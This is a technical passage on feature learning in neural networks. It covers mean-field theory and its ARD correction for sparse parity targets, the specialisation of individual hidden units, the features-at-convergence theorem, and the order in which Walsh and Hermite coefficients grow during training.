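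Plain mean-field theory predicts reasonably well when learning starts, but it poorly predicts how good the network becomes. After the onset, the test error of the trained networks falls rapidly as the training set grows, while the mean-field error falls much more slowly. The same pattern appears when the noise varies. Both the networks and the theory go from high to low error as κ decreases or P increases, but the theory's transition is shifted and more gradual.

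The networks also appear to tolerate more noise than the formula for κ_c predicts. Göring and colleagues report that moderate noise reduces the number of examples the networks need, and that the boundary has a kink around κ = 0.05. The infinite-data formula predicts that the networks learn nothing at that noise level.

Göring, Mingard and colleagues, in *Weight Anisotropy in Mean-Field Theory*, attribute the underestimate to the standard theory tracking only averages. In the trained networks, the weights on relevant inputs grow mainly in a few units, and the theory misses this. The next section describes the growth and the corrected theory.

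*Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) warns that if features become relevant only above some amount of data, interpretability tools that rely on stable features may fail below that amount.

### Kernels that change during training

For γ = 1/2, the mean-field equation for a parity target can be rearranged into the same form as the kernel formula:

m_S = λ̃/(λ̃ + τ), where λ̃ = ⟨J_S(w)²/(1 + σ_a²M(w)/(κ²N))⟩.

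λ̃ is an average over the trained weights instead of the initial ones. At κ = 0.005, a coefficient of 0.9 requires λ̃ to be about 0.0002, over 2,000 times the eigenvalue in the kernel limit. Göring and colleagues similarly link the onset to an outlying eigenvalue in the trained network's kernel, in the direction of the target.

Other theories start from the changing kernel. *From Kernels to Features* (Rubin, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways training can change it. In kernel rescaling, training multiplies the whole kernel by a number, and the network generalises about as well as a fixed kernel would. In kernel adaptation, the kernel also changes direction in response to the data. In the parity task, rescaling would enlarge the eigenvalues of all 52,360 four-bit parities equally, so the network would still have to use the data to tell them apart. Adaptation can enlarge only the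 target's eigenvalue.

*Applications of Statistical Field Theory in Deep Learning* (2025) shows that the two descriptions agree for a two-layer linear network with mean-field scaling (γ = 1). With standard scaling (γ = 1/2), fully connected networks need an additional correction for random fluctuations. *Adaptive kernel predictors from feature-learning infinite limits of neural networks* (2025) extends the adaptive approach to networks with several hidden layers, where each layer's kernel depends on the data and on the layer before it.

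Feature learning can also be hard to detect from the coefficients. *Microscopic and collective signatures of feature learning in neural networks* (2025) studies two-layer networks with standard scaling whose width grows in proportion to the number of examples. In its theory, the hidden units develop structured features, but the mean output has the same form as in the kernel limit with a different effective temperature, so only τ would change in the formula for the feature coefficients. Coefficients that match a kernel formula are therefore weak evidence that the hidden units have not changed. A different τ alone cannot explain the parity experiment, however, because the fixed kernel would still treat all four-bit parities alike.

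### How many examples does alignment require?

Rubin, Davidovich and Ringel (2026), in *Mitigating the Curse of Detail*, estimate the onset without solving for the coefficients. They define the alignment of a network f with a target y as

A_f = ⟨f, y⟩/⟨y, y⟩,

which equals m_S when the target is a basis function χ_S. A good network must have an alignment close to 1.

They then ask how likely a network with random weights from the prior is to have such an alignment by luck. Let p₀ be that probability, r the noise variance per example and c the mean squared error of random networks on the training set. Training on P examples can raise the probability of strong alignment by at most a factor of exp(Pc/(2r)). Hence learning requires approximately

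P ≥ (2r/c) ln(1/p₀).

The probability p₀ is usually too hard to calculate, so Rubin and colleagues compare rough estimates for different ways the network could align. For a two-layer network with γ = 1/2, one possibility is that s of the N hidden units align strongly with the relevant direction. Such weights are improbable, which adds about sd to ln(1/p₀). The output must then come from those s units, which adds about N/s. The sum is smallest at s = √(N/d), where it is of order √(dN). If no units align, ln(1/p₀) is of order d^m for a polynomial target of degree m.

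Rubin and colleagues tested the prediction on a cubic Hermite target, using networks with as many hidden units as inputs. In that case √(dN) equals d, so the number of examples needed should grow in proportion to d, not d³. The measured number needed for an alignment of 0.1 did grow in proportion to d.

This result can be compared with the critical noise of Göring and colleagues. In their convention r = κ²P, so P cancels from the inequality and leaves a limit on the noise:

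κ² ≤ c/(2 ln(1/p₀)), which is of order 1/√(dN).

For γ = 1/2, the approximate formula for κ_c² depends on d and N in the same way. This agreement is reassuring because the two calculations are different: one finds when small weights become unstable, and the other estimates how improbable a good random network is. However, the tasks and activation functions also differed, and neither calculation determines the numerical constant reliably.

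The inequality is a lower bound on the number of examples, so meeting it does not guarantee success. Rubin and colleagues note that the bound can become uninformative when the noise is very small or the network uses mean-field scaling, because the network may then align with the target only on its training examples.

### Does a very wide network still learn features?

The approximate critical noise is proportional to N^(−γ/2), so at a fixed κ a sufficiently wide network fails to reach the onset. For the four-bit parity at κ = 0.005, the formula gives a limit of about 700,000 hidden units when γ = 1/2, but only about 840 when γ = 1. This may be surprising, since mean-field scaling is reputed to preserve feature learning at large width.

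That reputation depends on reducing the noise as the network grows. In the single-unit distribution, the strength of the data's pull on the input weights depends on κ²N^γ. If this product grows with N, the pull vanishes and the units keep their initial distribution. If it stays constant, the pull remains:

| Output scaling | Noise as N grows | κ²N^γ | Result at infinite width |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1/2 | κ² constant | grows as √N | Units keep their initial distribution; kernel regression |
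| γ = 1 | κ² constant | grows as N | Units keep their initial distribution; output goes to zero |
| γ = 1 | κ² proportional to 1/N | constant | Units can align with the target |

If γ = 1 and κ² = κ₀²/N, the critical value of κ₀ for the four-bit parity approaches 0.145 as the width grows, instead of falling to zero. Lowering κ² this way reduces both the noise and the weight decay, since both are proportional to the temperature. It has the same effect on the posterior as multiplying the training error by N.

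Dmitry and Lauren point out that the kernel limit lacks feature learning because of how one takes the limit, not because the width is infinite. *Width-Robust Learnability in Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) describes the alternative limit as reweighting each unit's prior by factors that depend on the network's average output. *Beyond NNGP* (2026) studies kernels in a posterior that multiplies the loss by the width. The most probable kernel is then a compromise between being likely under the prior and fitting the data, and it differs from the fixed kernel whenever any label is nonzero.

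A smaller output scale promotes feature learning because the units have to change more to produce the same output. Until they do, the error stays large and keeps changing the hidden layer's weights. *Critical feature learning in deep neural networks* (2024) finds this effect in deeper networks, where scaling down only the final output strengthens kernel adaptation in every layer.

The benefit can be large for parities. *Feature Learning via Mean-Field Langevin Dynamics* (Suzuki et al., 2023) proves that a noisy training method in the mean-field regime can learn a k-bit parity without k appearing in the exponent of d, whereas k does appear there for kernel methods.

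The noise can also be adjusted when γ = 1/2. The formula for κ_c implies that the onset still occurs at large width if κ² falls as 1/√N. But this also makes the kernel penalty τ vanish, so a good fit to the training data is no longer a sign that the features have changed. *The Impact of Likelihood Tempering on the Limiting Predictive Moments* (2026) studies the related question of how fast the temperature must fall with width, in linear networks with this scaling, to keep the prior from dominating an approximate posterior.

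Mean-field scaling makes a network more sensitive to noise, which *Kernel Renormalization in Bayesian Deep Neural Networks* (2026) acknowledges as a possible limitation. It argues that the low-noise limit is still realistic because rounding errors are small and practitioners usually reduce the learning rate during training, which also reduces the noise from small batches.

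## What does the average hide about individual hidden units?

A feature coefficient is a sum over hidden units, so it gives the total but not how much each unit adds to it. Hidden unit i contributes

c_i = N^(−γ) a_i J_S(w_i)

to the coefficient of a target χ_S, and m_S is the sum of these contributions. Very different sets of contributions can have the same sum.

### Same coefficients, different units

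The eight-unit network that computes a four-bit parity gives an exact example. Place it in a layer of 512 units and set all the weights of the other 504 units to zero. Each of the eight active units contributes 1/8 to m_S and the silent units contribute nothing. Call this the sparse layer. (The examples here leave out the scale factor N^(−γ), which larger output weights can offset.)

We can build an even layer by replacing each of the eight units with 64 copies that have 1/64 of its output weight. All 512 units in this layer are active, and each contributes 1/512. The even and sparse layers compute the same function, so all their coefficients are the same in any basis. The mean contribution is also 1/512 in both, but no unit in the sparse layer contributes that amount.

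Weight decay need not favour either arrangement. A ReLU unit's contribution to the output is proportional to the product of its output weight and the scale of its input weights. Each of the 64 copies can therefore have input and output weights 1/8 the size of the original's and still add 1/64 of what the original unit did. The squared weights of all the copies then add up to those of the original. *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (2026) analyses such splits, including unequal ones, and argues that as a hidden layer widens, the posterior of each weight looks more like the prior and the weights become less correlated. The weights of a wide network may then look almost untrained individually, even if the network has learned its task.

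Adding a pair of units that cancel also leaves every coefficient unchanged. For example, we can give two silent units in the sparse layer weights of 1 on the four relevant bits and output weights of 4 and −4. They then contribute −1 and +1 to m_S, far larger in magnitude than any other unit's contribution.

### How many units carry the target in trained networks?

In the four-bit parity experiment, the trained networks resemble the sparse layer. Göring and colleagues found that only 9 of 512 hidden units correlated strongly with the target after the onset of learning. In those nine units, the weights on the four relevant inputs were much larger than those on the other 31. With 100 training examples, the distribution of a_i J_S(w_i) had a sharp peak at zero. With 1,000 examples, it had long tails, but the values for most units were still close to zero.

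A rough calculation shows how unusual the nine units must be. If they supply a coefficient of 1 in equal parts, each contributes 1/9, which is 57 times the average over the layer. With γ = 1/2, a_i J_S(w_i) then has to be √512/9 ≈ 2.5. A unit with a weight of size α on each relevant bit has an overlap of size α/4, so the product of α and the output weight must be about 10. The weight-decay penalty is smallest when α ≈ 0.9 and the output weight is about 11. The initial standard deviations are 0.17 for the input weights and 1 for the output weights, so α is more than five standard deviations from zero and the output weight is more than ten. The weights on the relevant inputs therefore have a heavy-tailed distribution, meaning that extreme values are much more common than in a Gaussian with the same variance.

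The phrase "how strongly the average neuron aligns" is therefore arithmetically correct but misleading as a description of a typical unit, because over 98% of the units in this network have little to do with the target.

The number of specialised units depends on the activation function, the output scaling and the task. Rubin and colleagues studied networks that use the error function, a smooth S-shaped curve, to learn a cubic Hermite target. They estimated that about √(N/d) units specialise. When they widened the network and kept the number of inputs and examples fixed, the average number of outlying units grew linearly with √(N/d), as predicted. The specialised share of the layer therefore shrinks as the network widens. With mean-field scaling, the same reasoning gives about N/√d specialised units, a share that stays constant as the network widens. For ReLU networks on a parity task, they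 predict a finite number of specialised units and the size of their weights, which is consistent with the nine units in Göring and colleagues' experiment.

A network can also learn part of its target before any hidden unit specialises. *Statistical physics of deep learning* studies wide Bayesian networks that learn from the outputs of a target network. Below a threshold amount of data, their performance hardly depends on the detailed distribution of the target network's hidden weights. Above it, individual hidden units start to align with individual units of the target network.

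Different units may also specialise in different inputs. In *Revenge of Monosemanticity*, Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer networks with 4,096 hidden units on data from 25 clusters in 60 dimensions. In each cluster, one coordinate identified the cluster and another determined the target. They counted a unit as specialised if its weight vector had a cosine of at least 0.9 with the plane of one cluster's two coordinates. They then measured how much of the unit's mean square activation came from inputs in that cluster. The table below includes ReGLU and SwiGLU, which are gated activations that multiply two weighted sums of the inputs after passing one through a nonlinear function.

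| Activation | Active units | Share of active units that specialised | Share of specialised units with most of their activation from one cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 3,879 | 16% | 66% |
| GELU (a smooth version of ReLU) | 431 | 78% | 46% |
| ReGLU | 406 | 44% | 96% |
| SwiGLU | 249 | 58% | 72% |

When Abedsoltan and colleagues randomised the directions of the weights, almost no units met the criterion, so chance does not explain the specialisation. Aligned weights do not guarantee selective activation, however. In the GELU results, more than half of the specialised units got most of their activation from other clusters.

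Other networks spread the computation more widely. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) examines networks that generalise long after fitting their training data. With ordinary backpropagation and the Adam optimiser, the outgoing weights of the 256 units in the first hidden layer were about as concentrated as if 154 units had equal weights and the rest had none. About 84 units were nearly unused.

### Input feature selection

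Göring and colleagues attribute the specialised units in the parity experiment to a feedback loop that they call input feature selection. It follows from the gradient of −ln p with respect to one unit's input weights, where p is the posterior:

(d/σ_w²) w_i + (a_i/(κ²PN^γ)) Σ_μ r_μ φ′(w_i · x^μ) x^μ.

The first term is weight decay. The second comes from the data, where r_μ = f(x^μ) − y(x^μ) is the network's error on example μ. The same errors appear in every unit's gradient, but each unit's own weights determine how those errors affect it.

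Some units happen to start out slightly better aligned with the target. They receive larger updates, which improve their alignment and make the next updates larger. As these units begin to produce the target, the network's errors shrink, which weakens the data term for the units that have fallen behind, and weight decay keeps those units small. The successful units grow mainly along the inputs that matter for the task.

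Göring and colleagues acknowledge that the feedback loop is a hypothesis. It describes events during training, whereas their theory describes the distribution of the weights after very long training. If SGLD has fully converged to that distribution, an early lead no longer matters, and the few large units must persist because such arrangements are probable under the posterior. The heavy tails are consistent with the feedback loop but do not show that it caused them.

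Plain mean-field theory gives much weaker tails. In their first paper, Göring and colleagues attribute this to all units coming from the same distribution and responding to the same average output, so that they are all pushed towards the target in the same way. This can't be the whole explanation, because independent draws from one distribution need not look alike. If each unit has a 1.8% chance of having large weights, a layer of 512 will contain about nine such units. Dmitry and Lauren's independently trained units even reproduced a clover-shaped weight distribution, although that task had only two inputs and unlimited data.

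The 2026 versions of the work have a different emphasis. In *How feature learning breaks the curse of dimensionality in isotropic data*, Göring and colleagues attribute input feature selection to training, which effectively regularises the weights on relevant inputs less than those on other inputs. Plain mean-field theory cannot represent this difference because it applies the same weight-decay penalty to every input.

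### One precision for each input

The corrected theory, MF-ARD (mean field with automatic relevance determination), lets the penalty vary between inputs. Automatic relevance determination is an established Bayesian technique for learning which inputs matter. The weights on input j have a Gaussian prior with variance 1/ρ_j, where the precision ρ_j is a new unknown. The higher the precision, the more strongly the prior holds those weights near zero.

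Each precision has a gamma prior, a standard distribution for positive quantities, with shape α₀ and mean d/σ_w². On average the weights thus start with the same variance as before. Averaging over the possible precisions gives the heavy-tailed distribution

p(w_j) ∝ (β₀ + w_j²/2)^(−(α₀ + 1/2)), with β₀ = α₀σ_w²/d.

The rest of the theory barely changes. In the single-unit distribution, ½Σ_j ρ_j w_j² replaces the old weight-decay term. The equations for the coefficients m_A keep their form, and there is one additional equation for each input. For σ_w = 1 it is

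ρ_j = (α₀ + N/2) / (α₀/d + (N/2)⟨w_j²⟩),

where ⟨w_j²⟩ is the mean square weight on input j under the single-unit distribution. To solve the theory, one updates the distribution, the coefficients and the precisions in turn until they stop changing.

This rule creates positive feedback. In the parity experiment, N = 512, d = 35 and α₀ = 4. Before training, ⟨w_j²⟩ is 1/35 and the rule gives a precision of 35. If fitting the data doubles the mean square weight on a relevant input, its precision falls to 17.6. Lower precision means a weaker penalty, so the weights grow further, which lowers the precision again.

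The gamma prior has only a weak effect on keeping ⟨w_j²⟩ near its initial value. If the data had no effect on input j, each update would bring ⟨w_j²⟩ only 1.5% closer to that value, so small effects accumulate. If the data make ⟨w_j²⟩ 1% larger in each round than the precision alone would imply, it settles at 2.8 times its initial value. If the data make it 2% larger, it keeps growing until the data's effect weakens, for example because the network has learned most of the target.

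### How well does the corrected theory fit?

For the four-bit parity, Göring and colleagues compared the test errors of trained networks, plain mean-field theory and MF-ARD over the same training-set sizes and noise levels as before. MF-ARD closely reproduces the position and sharpness of the boundary between high and low error, and it also reproduces the kink near κ = 0.05. The distribution of its weights on the four relevant inputs has heavy tails, and its distribution of a J_S(w) has the long tails that plain mean-field theory lacks.

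They repeated the comparison on a single-index target, a function that depends on its inputs only through one weighted sum. The target was the degree-4 Hermite polynomial of a sum of two inputs, each with weight 1/√2. The networks had 18 standard Gaussian inputs and 1,024 ReLU units with biases. They trained the networks on between 50 and 75,000 examples, and MF-ARD again reproduced the pattern of test errors.

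These results support the idea that input-dependent regularisation is what was missing, but they don't show that it follows from the original posterior. The trained networks have a fixed prior with the same variance for every input, whereas MF-ARD learns the variances from the data, so it approximates their Bayesian model using a different model's prior. Göring and colleagues justify the change by arguing that the heavy-tailed weights matter more than the interactions that produce them. MF-ARD also has an adjustable parameter, α₀, which they set to 4 for the parity target and 0.1 for the single-index target. They report that the exact value makes little difference because α₀ is much smaller than N.

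Both targets depend on only a few of the original inputs, which suits a theory with one precision per input. If the single-index target had depended equally on all 18 inputs, the 18 precisions could fall together but could not single out the relevant direction. The networks could still find it, because rotation leaves the Gaussian inputs, the weight prior and the training noise unchanged. To treat both cases alike, the theory would need a full matrix of precisions that can favour any direction. Göring and colleagues acknowledge that their approach may work best for sparse tasks.

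### Critical noise with and without the correction

In plain mean-field theory, the critical noise κ_c for a k-bit parity depends mainly on the resistance from weight decay, dk/σ_w². MF-ARD replaces this with the sum of the k relevant precisions. Göring and colleagues prove, under an assumption discussed below, that these precisions fall to a level independent of d, while those on the irrelevant inputs remain of order d. The resistance is then of order k, so at fixed width

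- κ_c² is of order 1/√(dk) in plain mean-field theory, and
- κ_c² is of order 1/√k in MF-ARD.

The plain formula gives κ_c ≈ 0.03 for the parity experiment. If the relevant precisions fall from 35 to 1, κ_c rises to about 0.07. They have to fall to about 4.5 for learning to begin at κ = 0.05. So MF-ARD can account for learning at a noise level where plain mean-field theory predicts none.

The theorem assumes that the symmetry between relevant and irrelevant inputs has already broken. After a limited number of rounds of the solution procedure, the mean square weight on every relevant input must exceed that on every irrelevant input by a fixed amount that does not depend on d. In high dimensions, this gap isn't small compared with the initial mean square weight, although Göring and colleagues describe it as very small. With 10,000 inputs, the initial mean square weight is 0.0001, so a gap of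 0.01 means the relevant weights have grown to about ten times their initial size.

Without that head start, every precision is still d and the plain threshold applies. The theorem shows that MF-ARD can greatly amplify an existing head start, but not how the head start arises. With finite data, chance differences between inputs or between units might supply it. The theorem assumes unlimited data, so it concerns the noise threshold and not the number of examples. The 2026 abstract describes a threshold that depends on k instead of d and says that the theory "provably breaks the curse of dimensionality", the rapid growth in difficulty as inputs are added. The proof in the earlier paper supports this only for the noise threshold and only given the head start.

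### What to report beside the mean

The most direct way to supplement a coefficient is to plot a histogram of the contributions c_i. The histogram distinguishes the sparse layer from the even one and shows whether large positive and negative contributions cancel. Several numbers can summarise the histogram or add information about the weights.

The sum of squared contributions, Q = Σ_i c_i², is N times their second moment, and positive and negative contributions cannot cancel in it. In the eight-unit network, each unit contributes +1/4 or −1/4 to the coefficient of every relevant single bit, so Q is 1/2 for each of these bits even though their coefficients are zero. For the target, Q is only 1/8.

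Dividing the squared coefficient by Q gives a participation ratio, or effective number of contributing units:

n_eff = m_S²/Q.

If n units contribute equally and the rest contribute nothing, n_eff equals n. In an untrained network, the contributions are independent with mean zero, so m_S² equals Q on average and n_eff is typically around 1 or lower. A value well above 1 means that many units contribute with the same sign, and a value far below 1 means that the contributions largely cancel. One dominant unit also gives a value near 1, so the histogram is still needed.

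Sampling error inflates Q, just as it inflates the sum of squared coefficients. In the parity experiment, estimating the overlaps from 10,000 inputs adds about 0.00005 to Q for an untrained network, whose true Q is about 10⁻⁷. When nine equal contributions add up to 1, Q is 0.11 and the bias is usually negligible. Splitting the sample in half removes the bias from Q, as it does from the sum of squared coefficients.

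Kernel alignment is the share of the units' activity that lies on the target:

Σ_i a_i² J_S(w_i)² / Σ_i a_i² M(w_i),

where M(w_i) is the unit's mean square activation. Göring and colleagues use this ratio to connect specialised units with an outlying eigenvalue of the trained network's kernel. For ReLU units without biases and a four-bit parity, it cannot exceed 1/32, so it should be judged against that maximum instead of 1.

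The input-weight covariance, WᵀW, shows which inputs the units use. Each row of W holds one unit's input weights, so the entry for inputs j and k is Σ_i w_ij w_ik, and each diagonal entry is the total squared weight on one input. Dividing the diagonal entries by N gives the mean squares that MF-ARD uses to set its precisions.

The next table shows these measures for four layers that all compute the same parity. The even layer has the scaled-down copies with equal weight decay. The layer in the last column adds two units that respond only to an irrelevant fifth bit and cancel each other out. Their input weights are 2, and their output weights are 4 and −4.

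| Measure | Sparse layer | Even layer | Sparse layer plus a cancelling pair on the four relevant bits | Sparse layer plus a cancelling pair on bit 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient m_S | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sum of squared contributions Q | 0.125 | 0.002 | 2.125 | 0.125 |
| Effective number of units | 8 | 512 | 0.47 | 8 |
| Kernel alignment | 0.031 | 0.031 | 0.031 | 0.002 |
| Total squared weight on bit 1 | 8 | 8 | 10 | 8 |
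| Total squared weight on bit 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 |

No single measure separates all four. The effective number of units measures how the target is spread across the layer but misses the pair on bit 5. Kernel alignment and the covariance detect that pair but cannot distinguish the sparse layer from the even one.

A participation ratio can also count basis functions instead of units. The activation of one unit in the eight-unit network is spread over the equivalent of 6.7 Walsh functions, while the output contains only one. The opposite can happen in networks that learn addition modulo p. *Symmetry without a manifold* (2026) calculates the ratio for each unit and for the whole layer, and neither can be inferred from the other. In networks that solve the task, each unit carries a single Fourier frequency, but the layer can contain many.

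### What determines the input-weight covariance?

Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues (2025), in *The Features at Convergence Theorem*, derived an equation for WᵀW in networks trained with weight decay. (The 2026 conference version has the title *FACT*.) Suppose training minimises the average loss ℓ_μ over P examples plus (λ/2) times the sum of squared weights. If training has reached a point where the gradient with respect to W is zero, then

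WᵀW = −(1/(Pλ)) Σ_μ (∇_x ℓ_μ)(x^μ)ᵀ,

where ∇_x ℓ_μ lists how much the loss on example μ changes with each input. The proof takes two steps. Setting the gradient to zero makes λW equal to minus the average data gradient. Multiplying both sides by Wᵀ turns derivatives with respect to the hidden units' weighted sums into derivatives with respect to the inputs, by the chain rule. The same result holds for later layers, with the layer's own inputs in place of x.

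For a ReLU network without biases, this equation leads to a direct link with the feature coefficients. Let the loss be ½(f − y)², the target be χ_S and the training set cover all inputs equally. Doubling every input doubles the output of such a network, so the sum over inputs of x_j ∂f/∂x_j is f itself. Adding up the diagonal entries of WᵀW then gives

total squared input weight = (m_S − Σ_A m_A²)/λ.

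The Walsh coefficients determine the total but not how it is divided among the inputs. The division depends on the derivatives ∂f/∂x_j, and so on how the network behaves between +1 and −1, which the coefficients do not describe.

SGLD never settles at a point with zero gradient, but a similar equation holds on average over its long-run distribution. The noise adds Nσ_w²/d, the expected value before training, to each diagonal entry. The remaining term is the change due to the data.

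Boix-Adsera and colleagues tested their equation on ReLU networks with five hidden layers, trained on images of handwritten digits and everyday objects. At the end of training, the two sides of the equation were highly correlated and generally agreed better than the two sides of the Neural Feature Ansatz. That earlier conjecture says that WᵀW is proportional to a power of the average gradient outer product, a matrix that measures how sensitive the output is to changes in each direction of input space.

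The inputs that most affect a network's output on typical data do not always have the largest weights. In one constructed example, the target is 0.02x₁x₂ + x₃x₄, and nearly all the inputs are (1, 1, 0, 0). The output there responds only to x₁ and x₂, so the average gradient outer product is concentrated on them. But the network needs much larger weights on x₃ and x₄ to produce the larger term on the few remaining inputs. After training, the new equation's prediction had a cosine similarity of 0.994 with WᵀW, while the conjecture's prediction, which uses the average gradient outer product, had a similarity below 0.068.

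Boix-Adsera and colleagues also used the theorem to test input selection without hidden units. They fitted a kernel method to parities of two, three and four out of 50 bits, reweighted the inputs using their equation, and repeated the process. The method identified the relevant bits in each case, using 50,000 examples for the four-bit parity. With 25,000 examples, it showed an abrupt transition like those in neural networks. Learning which inputs matter can therefore produce such a transition without individual units to specialise, which supports the approach of MF-ARD.

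The equation describes converged networks but doesn't explain much about how they converged. The correlation between its two sides was low for most of training and rose sharply only near the end. The equation also requires weight decay. Because its right-hand side uses the trained network's gradients, it cannot predict the covariance before training.

Even an accurate covariance can miss structure that is visible in individual units. In the 25-cluster task of Abedsoltan and colleagues, 50 of the 60 coordinates matter to at least one cluster, so the diagonal of WᵀW identifies only ten as irrelevant. They compared neural networks with a kernel method that learns a single matrix of this kind for all inputs. The two performed similarly with one or two clusters. As the number of clusters grew, the kernel method lost much of its advantage over a fixed kernel, while the neural networks outperformed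 both.

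## In what order do the coefficients grow during training?

Measuring the coefficients at intervals during training gives a curve for each basis function. These curves show which parts of the target the network learned first, while the final coefficients alone do not reveal this order.

Suppose training follows gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with very small steps, on half the mean squared error over all inputs. The error has one term per coefficient, so by the chain rule

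dm_A/dt = Σ_B Θ_AB (y_B − m_B), where Θ_AB = ∇m_A · ∇m_B

and ∇ stands for the derivatives with respect to all the weights. Ma, Guo and Fattahi (2022), in *Behind the Scenes of Gradient Descent*, derive the same rule for small discrete steps. The diagonal entry Θ_AA measures how strongly the weights can move m_A. An off-diagonal entry lets an error in one coefficient move another. Together, the entries are the neural tangent kernel written in the chosen basis.

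### A fixed kernel

In the kernel limit, Θ stays constant during training. In the basis of the kernel's eigenfunctions it is also diagonal, with the eigenvalues λ_A as its entries, so each coefficient has its own equation. If the output starts at zero, the solution is

m_A(t) = y_A (1 − exp(−λ_A t)).

A coefficient reaches 90% of its final value at t = 2.3/λ_A, so functions with large eigenvalues are learned first. The table shows a target made of two eigenfunctions, χ₁ with eigenvalue 1 and χ₂ with eigenvalue 0.01, each with a target coefficient of 1.

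| Time t | Coefficient on χ₁ | Coefficient on χ₂ | Mean squared error | Coefficient on (χ₁ − χ₂)/√2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.01 | 1.12 | 0.44 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| 500 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.00005 | 0.005 |

The fraction m_A/y_A depends only on λ_A. The network's architecture, its initial weights and the input distribution therefore determine the order before training starts, and the target doesn't affect it. Each coefficient grows fastest at the start of training, when its error is largest, so even a slow coefficient grows gradually from the start, without a sudden jump later.

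The last column shows the same network in a different basis. The function (χ₁ − χ₂)/√2 is not part of the target, yet its coefficient rises to about 0.67 before returning to zero. In that basis, the network seems to learn this function and then unlearn it, although both eigenfunction coefficients only increase.

For high-dimensional inputs without special structure, the eigenvalues fall steeply with degree. Berthier, Montanari and Zhou (2023), in *Learning time-scales in two-layers neural networks*, note that a fixed kernel needs a time of order d^ℓ to learn polynomials of degree ℓ, where d is the input dimension. In 100 dimensions, each extra degree takes roughly 100 times as long.

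### When a coefficient is a product of weights

Two small simulations by Ma and colleagues show how much the order depends on how a model uses its weights. In both, the target function has coefficients 10, 5, 3 and 1. In the first simulation, the model is a weighted sum of 20 fixed orthonormal functions, so each weight is a coefficient and all the eigenvalues are equal. All four coefficients approach their target values at the same relative rate.

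In the second, the model represents a symmetric matrix as UUᵀ and learns U, so each coefficient is a sum of products of two weights. The diagonal entry Θ_AA is then 4m_A instead of a constant. If the off-diagonal entries are negligible, the coefficient follows

dm_A/dt = 4m_A (y_A − m_A).

Being close to zero now makes a coefficient grow slowly. Its early growth is exponential, at a rate proportional to the target coefficient y_A, so the order here does depend on the target, with the largest target coefficient learned first and the smallest last.

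A two-layer network also multiplies weights, since each output weight multiplies a function of the input weights. Suppose the target is the Hermite function h_p(v · x), and let ρ = w · v be the cosine between v and a hidden unit's weight vector w, which has length 1. The unit's overlap with the target is c_p ρ^p, so the signal that turns w towards v is proportional to the derivative, p c_p ρ^(p−1).

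In 100 dimensions, a random direction has ρ of about 0.1. The factor ρ^(p−1) is then 1 for a linear target (p = 1), 0.1 for p = 2, and 0.001 for p = 4. If we ignore constants and assume the output weight has the right sign, the unit initially follows dρ/dt = ρ^(p−1). Under this equation, ρ takes 0.4 units of time to grow from 0.1 to 0.5 if p = 1, 1.6 if p = 2, and 48 if p = 4.

For p = 4, the unit takes 37.5 of those 48 time units to get from 0.1 to 0.2, where its overlap with the target is still only 0.16% of the maximum. The overlap then grows 39-fold in the remaining 10.5 time units. Plotted against time, the coefficient stays flat for most of this period and then rises steeply, although the unit turns towards the target throughout.

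### The information exponent

In *Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference*, Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath (2020) use this effect to classify learning problems. They write the mean error as a function of ρ and expand it around ρ = 0, where a random direction starts. The information exponent k is the degree of the first nonzero term. For a target that depends on one direction, k is the lowest degree above 0 with a nonzero Hermite coefficient, provided the activation function also has a component of that degree.

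Small changes to a target function can change its information exponent. For example, x³ equals 3h₁ + √6 h₃, so its exponent is 1. Subtracting 3x leaves √6 h₃, whose exponent is 3.

Ben Arous and colleagues study online stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which uses a new example at every step. Up to logarithmic factors, online SGD needs on the order of d examples if k is 1 or 2, and d^(k−1) if k is 3 or more. A rough calculation explains the second figure. The gradient from one example has a random part of length about √d. With step size η, this part lengthens the weight vector, and rescaling the vector to length 1 shrinks ρ by about η²dρ. The signal adds about ηρ^(k−1) to ρ. At the starting value ρ = 1/√d, the signal's contribution is larger than this shrinkage only if η is below about d^(−k/2). The search takes d^((k−2)/2) units of time, and dividing by η gives d^(k−1) steps.

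In 100 dimensions, this is about a million examples for k = 4, ignoring constants. Once the unit has found the direction, it needs at most on the order of d more examples. So when k is 2 or more, training uses almost all the data while the coefficient is hardly moving.

The length of this search depends on the target's lowest degree, whereas the time for a fixed kernel depends on the target's highest degree. If the target contains every degree, the network finds the direction from the linear term and then learns the higher terms without another long search. It learns the constant first, then the linear term, the quadratic term, and so on, which Berthier and colleagues call the canonical learning order. Their analysis assumes very wide networks whose output weights train much faster than their input weights. The time for each degree then depends on the ratio of the two training speeds and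 does not grow with d. They prove this scenario in special cases and support it elsewhere with heuristic arguments and simulations. It fails if, for example, the target's constant and linear terms are both zero.

### Staircases

The same reasoning applies to products of different inputs. If a unit's activation function has a component of degree 3, then for small weights the unit's overlap with x₁x₂x₃ is proportional to w₁w₂w₃. The signal on w₃ is therefore proportional to w₁w₂. When all three weights are 0.1, this product is only 0.01, and the signals on w₁ and w₂ are equally weak.

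When the target is x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, learning each term makes the next one easier to learn. The first term immediately gives w₁ a signal of order 1. As w₁ grows, the signal on w₂ from x₁x₂, which is proportional to w₁, rises from 0.1 to order 1. Once w₂ has also grown, the third term gives w₃ a strong signal.

Targets of this kind first appeared in work by Abbe, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2021), in *The staircase property*, who proved that networks with a regular structure can learn them in polynomial time with a layer-by-layer training method. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, extended the idea to incomplete staircases. Their measure, the leap, is the largest number of new inputs that any term adds when the terms come in the best possible order. For bits, examples are:

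| Target | Leap | Predicted steps of online SGD, up to constants and logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ | 1 | d |
| x₁ + x₁x₂x₃ | 2 | d |
| x₁x₂x₃ | 3 | d² |
| x₁x₂x₃x₄ | 4 | d³ |

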